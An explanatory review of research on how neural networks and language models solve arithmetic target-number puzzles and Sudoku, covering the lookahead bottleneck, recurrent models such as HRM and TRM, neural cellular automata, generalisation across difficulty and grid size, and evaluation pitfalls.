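Part of the reason may be depth, the number of operations on the longest path from the root. A balanced four-number tree has a depth of 2, the same as a three-number tree, while the unbalanced ones have a depth of 3. But left-heavy and right-heavy trees are equally deep, so depth can't explain the difference between them.

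Park and colleagues' explanation is what they call the lookahead bottleneck. Consider a right-heavy solution from earlier:

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

A model that writes this from left to right has to write "8 ÷ (" first, which is right only because the other three numbers can make 1/3. In a left-heavy solution, such as (48 ÷ 4 − 2) ÷ 5 = 2, the complicated part comes first, so by the time the model has to choose the last operation, it has already written the numbers needed to calculate the intermediate result of 10.

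To measure how reliably the models use each pattern, Park and colleagues calculate its precision, the share of its uses that solve the puzzle. The average precisions on four-number puzzles are:

| Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2] − [2] (balanced) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| [3] − [1] (left-heavy) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| [1] − [3] (right-heavy) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| [2] ÷ [2] (balanced) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
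| [3] ÷ [1] (left-heavy) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| [1] ÷ [3] (right-heavy) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Only subtraction and division appear here because the order of terms in a sum or product doesn't matter. For example, Park and colleagues rewrite A × (B − C/D) with the longer part first, as (A − B/C) × D.

Balanced patterns score highest at every model size. Left-heavy patterns clearly beat right-heavy ones only in the smallest model, by 8 points for subtraction and 16 for division. In the 3B model the gap is 1 or 2 points, and in the 7B model right-heavy subtraction is slightly ahead. Differences between training runs are often larger than these gaps (the standard deviation for right-heavy division in the 7B model is 17 points). So the evidence that right-heavy patterns take longer to learn is fairly good, but the larger models mostly close the gap by the end of training.

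One way to test the explanation is to change the notation. In prefix notation, every operation comes before its operands, so A/(B − C/D) becomes div(A, sub(B, div(C, D))). The model then has to choose the root operation in advance for left-heavy expressions too. If lookahead is the problem, left-heavy and right-heavy expressions should become about equally hard. When Park and colleagues trained a 3B model with prefix notation, the gap in learning speed between the two mostly disappeared, while balanced patterns remained easier.

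This supports the explanation, although it would have been more convincing with the 1.5B model, which had a large gap in precision to begin with. The models also write in a scratchpad before they answer, where they could work out 3 − 8 ÷ 3 first and then decide to divide 8 by the result. The bottleneck must therefore come partly from their habit of trying whole expressions from left to right.

The supervised model, which learned from given solutions, improved in the opposite order on four-number puzzles, with right-heavy patterns first and balanced ones last. Because it used almost no pattern reliably, Park and colleagues had to lower the threshold for mastery from 80% precision to 50%. But on five-number puzzles, it still found balanced patterns most often and right-heavy ones least often.

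Park and colleagues conclude that the order comes from reinforcement learning and not from the puzzles. This doesn't fit well with their claim that the bottleneck is fundamental to autoregressive models, because the supervised model also writes from left to right. The results make more sense if lookahead mainly affects whether the model discovers a solution. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a right-heavy solution by chance before training can reinforce it, whereas supervised training provides one for every right-heavy puzzle. This is only a plausible reading, because there was just one supervised run of each kind.

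They looked for the same preference in Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. Among proofs that split a goal into two parts, the second part was longer in 35% of the model's supervised training examples but in 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. The supervised version of the model wasn't available for comparison, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the difference.

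### Structure and length

Park and colleagues' scores don't support their conclusion that solution structure, rather than problem length, is the main source of difficulty. Average accuracy falls by 63 to 72 percentage points from four numbers to six, depending on the model. At four numbers, the largest difference in precision between shapes with the same root operation is 27 points in the smallest model and 13 or less in the others. Accuracy and precision are different measures, but the drop from four numbers to six is much larger than the differences between shapes.

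Longer solutions also have worse structures, which may well explain some of the drop. A tree of depth 2 has room for only four numbers, so every six-number solution has a depth of at least 3. But the smallest model had a precision of 0.61 on its worst four-number shape and an average accuracy of only 0.10 across all six-number puzzles. Precision also falls when a number is added without adding depth. Three-number trees and balanced four-number trees both have a depth of 2, yet the models got at least 99% of their three-number answers right, while their precision on the balanced shapes in the table was 85% to 92%.

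Arithmetic mistakes adding up over more steps don't explain this either. A four-number solution has three operations and a six-number solution has five. If each operation were equally likely to go wrong at both sizes, the smallest model's accuracy would fall from 0.82 to 0.82^(5/3) ≈ 0.72.

The larger search is a more likely cause. The number of distinct calculations grows about a thousandfold from four numbers to six, but Park and colleagues raised the token limit only fourfold. Even a model that chose what to try as well with six numbers as with four would miss many more solutions.

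The study shows that shape matters among puzzles of the same size. One could separate shape from length by comparing depth-3 solutions that use four, five and six numbers, which is possible because a tree of that depth can hold up to eight. If accuracy stayed level across the three sizes, shape would be a better explanation than length.

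## Sudoku: testing puzzles harder than those in training

Most networks trained on Sudoku work on the whole grid at once rather than writing their answer from left to right. They start with a rough answer for every cell and improve it over many steps. On a hard puzzle, the user can run such a network for longer or restart it many times without retraining it. This makes these networks promising for puzzles harder than those they trained on, but it also makes their scores harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from the extra computation alone.

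### Solving a grid by repeated refinement

Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017), in *Recurrent Relational Networks*, trained an early network of this kind. Each of the 81 cells has a state, a list of numbers that can record which digits are still possible there. At every step, each cell receives a message from the 20 other cells in its row, column and box, and then computes a new state:

new *h* = *g*(*h*, *x*, *m*)

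Here *h* is the cell's old state, *x* is its clue (or a marker that the cell is blank) and *m* is the sum of the messages. The function *g* is a small neural network, and another small network computes the messages. All cells use the same two networks at every step. After any step, a third network can convert a cell's state into a probability for each digit.

In the 4×4 grid from the first section, messages from the clues 3, 2 and 4 could settle the top left cell as 1 in one step. The cell to its right could still be 1 or 2 after that step, but a message from the top left cell would then rule out 1, leaving 2. Nobody programs this procedure into the network, but when Palm and colleagues plotted a trained network's probabilities for a row with the clues 6 and 4, the network had ruled out both digits in the row's other cells after one step.

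The formula includes the clues at every step, so the state doesn't have to preserve them. Training also compares the network's answer with the solution after every step, not just the last one. The solution is the same at every step, so this encourages the network to approach it and stay there.

Palm and colleagues trained their network with 32 steps. On test puzzles with 17 clues, it solved 94.1% after 32 steps and 96.6% after 64, so doubling the steps fixed about two fifths of the failures. A version with only one step solved no puzzles, and even puzzles with 33 clues needed about ten steps.

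The network extrapolated to more steps than it was trained with, but not to harder puzzles. Its training set had equal numbers of puzzles at each clue count from 17 to 34, so it had practised on many 17-clue puzzles. The connections between cells also give the network part of the rules, since they determine which cells can affect each other. When Palm and colleagues erased every cell's row and column number after training, the score hardly changed (96.7%).

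### HRM and TRM: learning from 1,000 puzzles

Two recurrent reasoning models from 2025 popularised this approach: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Guan Wang and colleagues, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. TRM keeps two states, a workspace and a current answer. It updates the workspace several times, using the clues and the current answer, and then updates the answer once from the workspace. HRM also has a fast and a slow loop, but it has 27 million parameters, compared with TRM's 5 million.

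Both models train with deep supervision. After a number of updates, training compares the current answer with the solution and adjusts the parameters. The model then continues from where it was, and the process repeats. Training traces each error back through only the last few updates, which limits the computing resources needed to train on long runs.

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested published copies of HRM and TRM, trained on 1,000 puzzles, on random subsets of the Sudoku-Extreme test set. HRM solved 55.4%, and the TRM copy, which was another group's reproduction, solved 79.5%. If Davis and colleagues stopped after 100 failures, as they did in other experiments, HRM's score comes from about 224 puzzles and has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Freinschlag and colleagues' figure of 63.5% for HRM is slightly outside that margin.

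These scores measure learning from few examples, not generalisation to harder puzzles. The figure of "1,000 puzzles" is also a little misleading, because the models trained on altered copies too, for example with the digits relabelled. A network built by Davis and colleagues solved 99.99% of the test puzzles when trained with relabelled, rotated and reflected copies. It solved only 31.6% when neither training nor testing used such changes, because it had memorised the training puzzles.

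### Training on fuller grids and testing on emptier ones

Sudoku-OOD's test puzzles are harder than its training puzzles, with 47 to 64 blanks rather than 39 to 50. *C-voting* (2026) uses the same puzzles under the names Sudoku and Sudoku-hard. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) compare two models on Sudoku-OOD. One is AKOrN, a network by Takeru Miyato and colleagues (2024) whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The other is their own neural cellular automaton, in which each Sudoku cell receives information only from the eight cells around it. Even though the grid wraps around at its edges, a clue needs at least four steps to affect the most distant cells in its row.

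The automaton's runs differ from one another because the initial states are random and each cell has only an 80% chance of updating at any step. It can therefore make many attempts at a puzzle and submit one of them. These are the percentages of puzzles solved, with results on Sudoku-Extreme for comparison:

| Test | Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Operations per puzzle with many attempts |
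|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-OOD | AKOrN | 51.7 | 89.5 (4,096 attempts) | 97 trillion |
| Sudoku-OOD | Cellular automaton | 66.1 | 98.5 (2,048) | 24 trillion |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Probabilistic TRM | 87.3 | 98.8 (100) | 164 trillion |
| Sudoku-Extreme | Cellular automaton | 75.6 | 92.7 (512) | 190 trillion |

Probabilistic TRM is a version of TRM with randomness added, so that its attempts differ too.

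The automaton chooses among its attempts without access to the solution. For each cell, it calculates how closely the state matches the pattern for each digit, and takes the closest match as the cell's confidence. It averages this over all 81 cells to get the grid's confidence, and the attempt with the highest confidence becomes the answer. This probably works because a cell whose neighbours conflict is pulled towards several digits and matches none of them closely. Some other models can rank attempts by an energy function, a built-in measure of how well the state fits together. *C-voting* proposes using confidence instead in models that have no such function.

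The overlap between the training and test ranges explains little of the result. The test set has 1,000 puzzles for each of 18 numbers of blanks, only four of which lie within the training range. Even if the automaton solved all 4,000 puzzles in that range, it must have solved at least 56% of the sparser ones in one attempt ((0.661 × 18 − 4)/14) and at least 98% in 2,048 attempts. For AKOrN, the same calculation gives at least 38% and 86%.

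The automaton trained in runs of 48 steps, and a single attempt of that length solved about 50% of the test puzzles. Extending the attempt to 256 steps raised this to 66%, and choosing among 2,048 attempts raised it to 97%. Adding random noise to the states early in each run contributed the last 1.5 percentage points. Etcheverry and colleagues averaged over three random seeds at test time, so the headline figures don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

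In another test, a larger automaton trained on images of the easy puzzles with handwritten digits, and had to produce an image of the completed grid. It solved 87.8% of new easy puzzles but at most 18.9% of hard ones, even when it ran three times as long as in training. Using digit images from the training set raised the score on hard puzzles only to about 23%, so unfamiliar handwriting was not the main problem. These scores are for single attempts, so the fairer comparison is with the 66% on ordinary grids.

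### Masking more cells than in training

*DART* tests TRM on a milder version of the same shift. It makes puzzles by randomly masking 20% of the cells in solved grids for training and 30%, 40% or 50% for testing. The hardest test puzzles have about 40 blanks, roughly as many as the easiest training puzzles in Sudoku-OOD.

The paper also proposes a new training method. It blurs each correct digit slightly by adding noise, and trains a second network, the critic, to give these blurred solutions higher scores than TRM's answers. TRM then trains both to match the solution and to raise its score from the critic. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

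| Cells masked | TRM | TRM with critic | Estimated upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.5 | 96.0 | 96 |
| 40% | 78.2 | 81.5 | 88 |
| 50% | 32.4 | 38.0 | 73 |

The limits in the last column are estimates based on how many of the puzzles have more than one solution. *DART* describes no check for this, and random masking often produces such puzzles. Suppose a solved grid contains these four digits, in two rows that pass through the same two boxes:

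```
4 . . | 7 . .
7 . . | 4 . .
```

Swapping the 4s and 7s in the four cells gives another valid grid. If all four cells are blank, nothing in the puzzle shows which version is the stored solution, so a perfect solver would match it only half the time.

A typical solved grid probably has about 11.6 such rectangles, based on a count of the ways to fill three rows. With half the cells masked, each rectangle has a 5.5% chance of being all blank, which gives an average of λ = 0.64 blank rectangles per puzzle. If they occur independently, e^(−λ) ≈ 53% of puzzles have none and about 47% have at least one. A solver that guesses each rectangle correctly half the time would match the stored solution in e^(−λ/2) ≈ 73% of puzzles. Larger interchangeable groups of cells also exist, so the true limits are somewhat lower.

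TRM's score at 30% masking is therefore about as high as it could be. At 50%, the test itself probably causes a good part of the shortfall, though TRM still scores well below the limit. Accepting any valid grid, or discarding puzzles with more than one solution, would be an easy way to separate the test's effect from the model's errors.

Longer runs with twice the computation raised TRM's score at 50% masking only slightly, from 32.3% to 32.6% without the critic and from 37.5% to 38.5% with it. The reported scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their Sudoku checkpoints using validation puzzles with the same share of masked cells as the test puzzles. They conclude that the critic makes TRM more stable but doesn't solve the underlying search problem, since TRM still has no explicit way to check a guess and undo it.

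Davis and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small general-purpose language model, on puzzles with different numbers of blanks, and tested each version on puzzles with the same number of blanks as in its training. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the model solved 99.6% of puzzles with one blank, 71.9% with 16 and 16.4% with 32. The decline shows how quickly the task becomes hard to learn as blanks are added, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model can solve puzzles harder than those in training.

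The 99.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because picking a random digit 32 times would fill a single blank correctly in 1 − (8/9)^32 ≈ 98% of puzzles. Random guessing would almost never fill 32 blanks correctly, so the 16.4% reflects some skill, but not much. If all the puzzles were equally hard, it would correspond to a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt.

### Training on puzzles that need fewer guesses

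The number of blanks is only a rough measure of difficulty. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) instead divides Sudoku-Extreme by how often a conventional solver has to backtrack. The training set has 40,000 puzzles that need fewer than 38 backtracks, and the test set has 10,000 that need more. The model is a transformer that applies its single layer up to 30 times in training and 500 times in the test.

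Labovich compared different ways of building the loop. In one version, the network receives the clues only at the start. In another, called external recall, each loop begins by mixing the clues into the current state. In a third, internal recall, the clues affect only the change that the network makes to the state. If *s* is the state and *u* is the mixture of the state and the clues, the two kinds of recall are

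external: new *s* = *u* + *F*(*u*)

internal: new *s* = *s* + *F*(*u*)

where *F* is the learned update. (Each loop applies two updates of this kind, and external recall mixes in the clues only before the first.) Some versions also rescale the state after every update, which is called outer normalisation. These are the average percentages of puzzles solved over ten seeds, using the learning rate that worked best on new easy puzzles:

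| Clues | Normalised: easy | Normalised: hard | Not normalised: easy | Not normalised: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | 37.5 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| External recall | 47.3 | 16.8 | 52.2 | 21.3 |
| Internal recall | 57.8 | 34.7 | 27.1 | 2.1 |

An ordinary transformer with 15 separate layers and about twelve times as many parameters solved at most 3.9% of the easy puzzles and 0.2% of the hard ones.

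Feeding in the clues at every loop, called recall, helped in every comparison. Labovich explains that without recall, the network tends to lose information about the puzzle. To stay stable over hundreds of loops, it has to shrink small differences in its state, and if the puzzle is present only in the initial state, this also shrinks the differences between puzzles. If each loop multiplies a small difference by 0.96, almost nothing is left after 500 loops, whereas multiplying it by 1.01 makes it grow about 145-fold. With recall, the network can stay stable by discarding its earlier drafts, because it still receives the clues at every loop.

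The evidence for normalisation is more mixed. It greatly improved performance with internal recall but slightly reduced it with external recall. Labovich argues that normalisation helps the state settle, and measurements on trained models support this, but settling isn't the same as finding the solution. In a check on five easy puzzles per model, the best model's state settled on only two. The unnormalised model with external recall settled on all five but solved far fewer hard puzzles. Five puzzles are too few to say much, but the results don't suggest that stability alone explains the ranking.

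Even the best model fails 42% of the puzzles in its own training range. Its drop from 57.8% to 34.7% on hard puzzles is about what errors accumulating at a constant rate per step would produce if those puzzles took 1.9 times as many steps, and they may well take more. This estimate is unreliable because Sudoku puzzles of the same grade vary so much, but it shows why the drop alone isn't evidence that the procedure stops working on hard puzzles. Comparing the two best models is more informative. The gap between them grows from about 6 points on easy puzzles to 13 on hard ones, which suggests that the design of the loop affects how well the skill extends to harder puzzles.

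A solver's backtrack count is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a puzzle is for a network. On Sudoku-Extreme, the cellular automaton did worst on puzzles with roughly 6 to 16 backtracks, not on those with more than 54. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that the constraints in the middle group are more entangled, so the automaton gets stuck on grids that are almost right. A better measure that doesn't depend on the network being tested would still be hard to find, but it makes sense to report accuracy at several difficulty levels, not only above and below one cut-off.

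### Do thousands of attempts count as generalisation?

If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a puzzle on a single attempt, it will solve that puzzle at least once in 2,048 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.998^2048 ≈ 98%. The automaton could therefore have scored its 98.5% even if nearly all of its attempts at some of the hardest puzzles failed.

On the other hand, extra attempts help little without a good model. If a puzzle has 50 blanks and each could hold one of two digits, a random guess is right about once in 10^15 tries. The automaton must have learned something that applies to sparser grids than those it trained on, or 2,048 attempts would hardly help. Trial and error is also a normal part of solving hard Sudokus, so it would be odd to disqualify a model for using more of it on harder puzzles.

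The automaton generalises partially to harder puzzles when scored on a single attempt, which is the better measure of how reliably the learned procedure extends. The many-attempt score, which measures what the whole system can do, is 98.5%, so generalisation is nearly complete by that measure. Quoting the 98.5% as a single-run result would overstate the procedure's reliability.

The automaton's result depends on selecting a correct attempt as well as producing one, whereas pass@*k* would count any correct attempt, even if the automaton couldn't select it. In Sudoku, though, a short program could do the selecting by checking whether each grid obeys the rules and keeps the clues. If the puzzle has only one solution, a grid that passes must be correct. Confidence matters more for tasks without such a check, where it can be less reliable. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the automaton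 selects by majority vote. The correct answer was among its 64 most common outputs for 60.3% of tasks, but among the top two for only 48.8%.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of computation. One attempt by the automaton on Sudoku-OOD takes about 12 billion arithmetic operations, and one by Probabilistic TRM on Sudoku-Extreme takes 1.6 trillion. With 512 attempts per puzzle, the automaton needed 18.4 hours on H100 graphics processors for 110,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, or about 0.6 seconds each. Etcheverry and colleagues reduced this to about 0.15 seconds, with little change in accuracy, by pausing at intervals to discard most of the attempts that had reached identical grids and halve the number that continued.

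A conventional backtracking solver can solve the same puzzles with far less computation. Palm and colleagues note that these solvers finish any 9×9 puzzle in a fraction of a second. The hardest puzzle in the Sudoku-Extreme test set takes one of them 289 backtracks, while the automaton's 2,048 attempts of 256 steps each update the whole grid more than half a million times. The solver also never repeats a choice it has ruled out, whereas each of the automaton's attempts starts without information from the others. Freinschlag and colleagues add that a backtracking solver is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, and to prove it if none does.

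Davis and colleagues' network comes closer to this way of working. It keeps an explicit list of candidates for each cell and learns which ones to remove. At every step, it removes candidates once and then, unless the grid is solved or contradictory, guesses the digit in one undecided cell. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again from the original puzzle. Within 1,000 rounds of search, it solved 99.988% of Sudoku-Extreme and gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million evaluations. In nearly all the other failures, it ran out of time and gave no answer. Its learned deductions aren't guaranteed to be correct, but it can leave a puzzle unsolved, while the automaton always submits its most confident grid. Davis and colleagues trained and tested the network at the same difficulty, so it is still unknown how it would do after training only on easy 9×9 puzzles.

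## Sudoku: testing other grid sizes and easier puzzles

A model that has learned the rules of Sudoku should easily solve a small grid or a nearly finished one. Some models that solve most very hard 9×9 puzzles fail on both, and testing only on harder puzzles would miss these failures.

### From 9×9 to other sizes

Freinschlag and colleagues trained HRM, TRM and their own symbol-equivariant model only on 9×9 puzzles, then tested them on other sizes without further training. These are the percentages of puzzles solved, with the accuracy on blank cells in brackets:

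| Model | 4×4 | 9×9 | 16×16 | 25×25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0 (29) | 63.5 (86) | cannot run | cannot run |
| TRM | 0 (46) | 71.9 (90) | cannot run | cannot run |
| Symbol-equivariant | 95.5 (99) | 93.7 (98) | 0 (52) | 0 (31) |

HRM and TRM solved none of the 288 small (4×4) puzzles, and HRM's cell accuracy was barely better than picking one of the four digits at random. Unlike them, GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model, did better on the smaller grids, solving every 4×4 puzzle but only about 22% of the 9×9 ones.

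HRM and TRM can't run on the larger grids because they use a separate learned vector, called an embedding, and a separate output for each digit. Training on 9×9 puzzles never produces an embedding for 10.

The symbol-equivariant model keeps a vector for every pair of a cell and a symbol. If the top left cell contains the clue 7, the vector for that cell and 7 starts as a learned "present" vector, and the vectors for that cell and the other digits start at zero. All digits share one "present" vector, and blanks have a separate one. Each layer first passes information between cells, separately for each symbol, and then between symbols, separately for each cell. For example, the first step could record that a blank cell's row already has a 7, and the second could set the cell to 2 once the other eight digits are ruled out. At the end, every pair gets a score, and each cell is filled with its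 highest-scoring symbol.

The same weights process every digit, so swapping all the 3s and 7s in a puzzle swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else. HRM and TRM can only learn this symmetry approximately, from examples. A tenth digit only adds another set of pairs, although computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of symbols.

The symmetry explains only a small part of the model's lead on 9×9. When Freinschlag and colleagues kept the architecture but gave each digit its own starting vector, the score fell from 93.7% to 89.7%, still far above TRM's 71.9%.

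### Failing to represent a puzzle and failing to solve it

The entries for HRM and TRM on large grids are blank because these models cannot represent the puzzles, so the blanks are not evidence about what the models learned. The same is true of a TRM variant that solves 87.4% of 9×9 puzzles but can't run on any other size because its weights are for a fixed number of cells.

The symbol-equivariant model can represent 16×16 puzzles, so its score of zero reflects a failure to solve them. It may have failed partly because it ran for only 16 steps. On 9×9, extending the run to 128 steps raised its score from 93.7% to 98.8%, and larger grids probably need more steps. Its half-correct grids may also be useful as hints. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the model to guide a conventional solver.

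Unfamiliar geometry is another likely cause. Nandwani, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Models for Output-Space Invariance in Combinatorial Problems*, avoided this problem by telling their networks which cells share a row, column or box. They trained two extensions of Palm and colleagues' network on 9×9 puzzles. One has a true-or-false node for each cell-digit pair, much like the symbol-equivariant model, and it solved 99.6% of 12×12 puzzles and 27% of 16×16 puzzles. The other learned 16 digit embeddings during training by using a random nine of them for each puzzle, and it solved 88% of 12×12 puzzles and 20% of 16×16 puzzles.

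These scores come from different puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable with the symbol-equivariant model's zero. Both networks also did better on 10×10 than on 9×9, so size was a poor guide to difficulty. The results varied greatly between runs. On 15×15 puzzles, the network with true-or-false nodes averaged 63% over three runs with a standard deviation of 46 points, so at least one run must have done very badly. Still, the successes on 16×16 suggest that knowing the layout helps.

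Nandwani and colleagues also found that the network with 16 embeddings solved 90% of the 16×16 puzzles after further training on 24×24 ones. They conclude that it failed earlier because the extra embeddings were difficult to learn, not because of a limit on what the network could represent.

### What the zero on 4×4 means

HRM and TRM have embeddings for the digits 1 to 4 and can accept a grid of 16 cells, so missing symbols can't explain their failure on small puzzles. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that neither model learned the intrinsic rules of Sudoku. Another possible explanation is that changing the grid size scrambles the positions.

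Both models receive the grid as one long line of cells, and their position encoding registers how far apart two cells are in that line. On a 9×9 grid, the cell directly below another is nine places later. On a 4×4 grid, it is only four places later:

```
 1   2 |  3   4
 5   6 |  7   8
--------+--------
 9  10 | 11  12
13  14 | 15  16
```

Suppose a model has learned that a cell must differ from the one nine places later, which is correct on a 9×9 grid. On the small grid, this rule compares cells 1 and 10, which don't share a row, column or box. A model could therefore learn the constraints correctly for one layout and still apply them to the wrong cells on another.

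The symbol-equivariant model encodes row and column distances separately, so "one row down" means the same thing on any grid. It therefore handles both positions and symbols differently from HRM and TRM, and the 4×4 scores don't show which difference mattered. Freinschlag and colleagues also trained a TRM with the same row-and-column encoding, which solved 76.5% of 9×9 puzzles. Testing that TRM on 4×4 puzzles would help to separate the effects of the two differences.

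Even then, the model would have to handle 2×2 boxes instead of 3×3 ones, and nothing in the input marks their borders. The symbol-equivariant model's 95.5% doesn't prove that it found the new borders, because on a grid this small, following only the row and column rules often satisfies the boxes too. Of the 576 ways to fill a 4×4 grid without repeating a digit in any row or column, half also satisfy the boxes.

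The score of zero shows that HRM and TRM haven't learned the rules in a form independent of the grid's layout, but it is weaker evidence that they don't know the rules on a 9×9 grid.

### HRM and the single blank cell

Easy 9×9 puzzles avoid the layout problem. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, took completed grids, erased one row or even one cell, and gave them to HRM. The model remained stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Often it found the right answer within a few steps and then changed it. More rarely, it failed at every step to solve a puzzle with only one blank. HRM writes out all 81 cells, so it can also overwrite the clues.

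Ren and Liu trace this to the training. HRM's training method assumes that once the model has found the solution, further updates leave its state alone:

*z* = *F*(*z*, *x*)

Here *z* is the state, *x* is the puzzle and *F* is one update. A state that satisfies the equation is a fixed point. The training set contains only very hard puzzles, and training pushes every update to produce the whole solution at once. The model therefore gets little training in finishing an almost complete grid or leaving a finished one unchanged.

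To provide that practice, Ren and Liu added a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the blanks filled in. This eliminated the failures on simple puzzles and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. The architecture could evidently solve the easy puzzles, which had been outside the training range just as harder ones would have been.

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two published versions of TRM on 100 moderately easy puzzles, with 46 to 58 blanks, and both solved all of them. These puzzles still have far more than one blank, so the result doesn't show whether TRM shares HRM's weakness on nearly complete grids.

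### Does HRM reason or guess?

HRM's error, averaged over many hard puzzles, falls smoothly from one step to the next. Ren and Liu found that on a single puzzle, the error usually falls a little, stays level for many steps, and then suddenly drops to zero. The average would still fall smoothly if a few more puzzles reached zero error at each step.

During the level stretch, the state often stays near a wrong fixed point. Ren and Liu examined one of these by counting conflicts in the grid, where a digit that appears three times in the same row, column or box adds two. The count was low at the wrong fixed point and rose slightly on the way to the solution, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck there. They don't go as far as claiming that HRM works this way. Only some runs eventually escape. Ren and Liu interpret HRM's behaviour as guessing, in that it accepts the first fixed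 point it reaches, whether or not it is correct.

If that is right, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu ran HRM on several relabelled versions of each puzzle, and also ran ten checkpoints from the same training run. The answer was the majority vote among runs in which the model signalled that it had finished. These are the percentages of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved:

| Method at test time | Original training | With simplified copies |
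|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled versions | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

The 96.9% therefore comes from many attempts at each puzzle, possibly around 100 if every checkpoint tries ten versions. Only the simplified copies improve a single run, by 5 points. The gain from relabelling shows that HRM doesn't treat all digits alike, because a model that did would fail on the same puzzles however they were labelled.

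Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, conclude instead that HRM's method is "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They changed the model's slow state, the one updated less often, while the model was solving a puzzle. Replacing it with the state from another puzzle cut cell accuracy by more than 60 points and moved the answer towards the other puzzle's clues. Freezing it near the start lowered accuracy by 9 points, and freezing it later had a smaller effect. Copying a later state into an earlier step slightly improved the answer. The slow state seems to hold a draft solution that tends to improve.

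This fits Ren and Liu's findings better than the two labels suggest. Rodrigues and Kang averaged the effects they measured over hundreds of puzzles, so the effects would look gradual even if HRM solved each puzzle in one jump.

The evidence for "constraint-aware" is weaker. A simple classifier could tell from the state, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell's digit broke the row, column or box rule. But removing the information that the classifier used did no more harm than removing random parts of the state. Another classifier predicted with about 83% accuracy whether a cell was correct, but always guessing "correct" would have been right about 82% of the time.

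The clearer disagreement is about failed runs. Ren and Liu consider wrong fixed points the main limit on HRM's accuracy. Rodrigues and Kang tracked HRM's state on 200 puzzles and found that it settled during the 93 that HRM solved but kept oscillating during the 107 that it failed. They present this as support for Ren and Liu's account, but a state that keeps oscillating has not settled at a wrong fixed point. It might be circling one or wandering without being near one.

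Krishna and colleagues found that TRM's states also kept changing, and that many of the puzzles it failed to solve only needed more steps. Extending the run from 16 steps to 512 raised the share of puzzles solved from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other. TRM also showed the sudden step. In over 99% of the puzzles solved after step 16, one of its two states changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one.

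A network that solves a Sudoku suddenly may still have deduced the answer, because one deduction can unlock the rest of the puzzle and the network's internal state may make progress before its answer improves. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) studied a different network that refines its answer repeatedly, and found that puzzles with longer chains of deductions took more updates to solve (a correlation of 0.85), as one would expect if the network made the deductions one after another. Trying relabelled versions of a puzzle also helped this network, especially on puzzles with long chains. Improvement from extra attempts is therefore poor evidence of guessing, since a step-by-step procedure that sometimes makes mistakes also benefits from them.

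However, the puzzles that TRM never solved had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others, which is odd if TRM works through puzzles step by step. The ratings may not mean much here, since all the puzzles came from a list of the hardest known. A more direct test would be to check whether HRM also takes more steps on puzzles with longer chains of deductions.

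## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

Testers can't say that a puzzle is harder than anything a model trained on unless they know what it trained on. Companies that build large language models rarely publish their training data, so outside testers can't train on one range of difficulty and test on another. Instead, they run a complexity sweep, in which they start with puzzles that the model can solve, make them harder step by step, and record where its accuracy falls.

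### Sudoku scores in October 2026

In October 2026, Davis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles each. The models solved between 44% and 68% of them. These scores probably understate what the models can do, because many of the failures were answers that hit a token limit or requests that failed on the provider's side. The scores are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 31% to 58% for the lowest and 54% to 79% for the highest.

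Six months earlier, in April 2026, three older models had solved none of 200 such puzzles. Some of the improvement may come from different test conditions, but scores in this field go out of date quickly.

*Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, September 2025) reported the earlier, well-known result that five language models solved no randomly generated 9×9 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were general-purpose models, while o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 spent about eight and a half minutes on each puzzle and reached a cell accuracy of 41%, while GPT-4o took less than two seconds and reached 45%.

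Each reasoning model was tested on only ten puzzles and solved none, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%. Still, the puzzles were much easier than Sudoku-Extreme. Giannoulis and colleagues found that simple rules and at most one well-chosen guess are enough to solve about 99.8% of them. They observed that the models couldn't go back and correct a wrong deduction. That was a fair description of those models, but we can't assume it holds for models released a year later.

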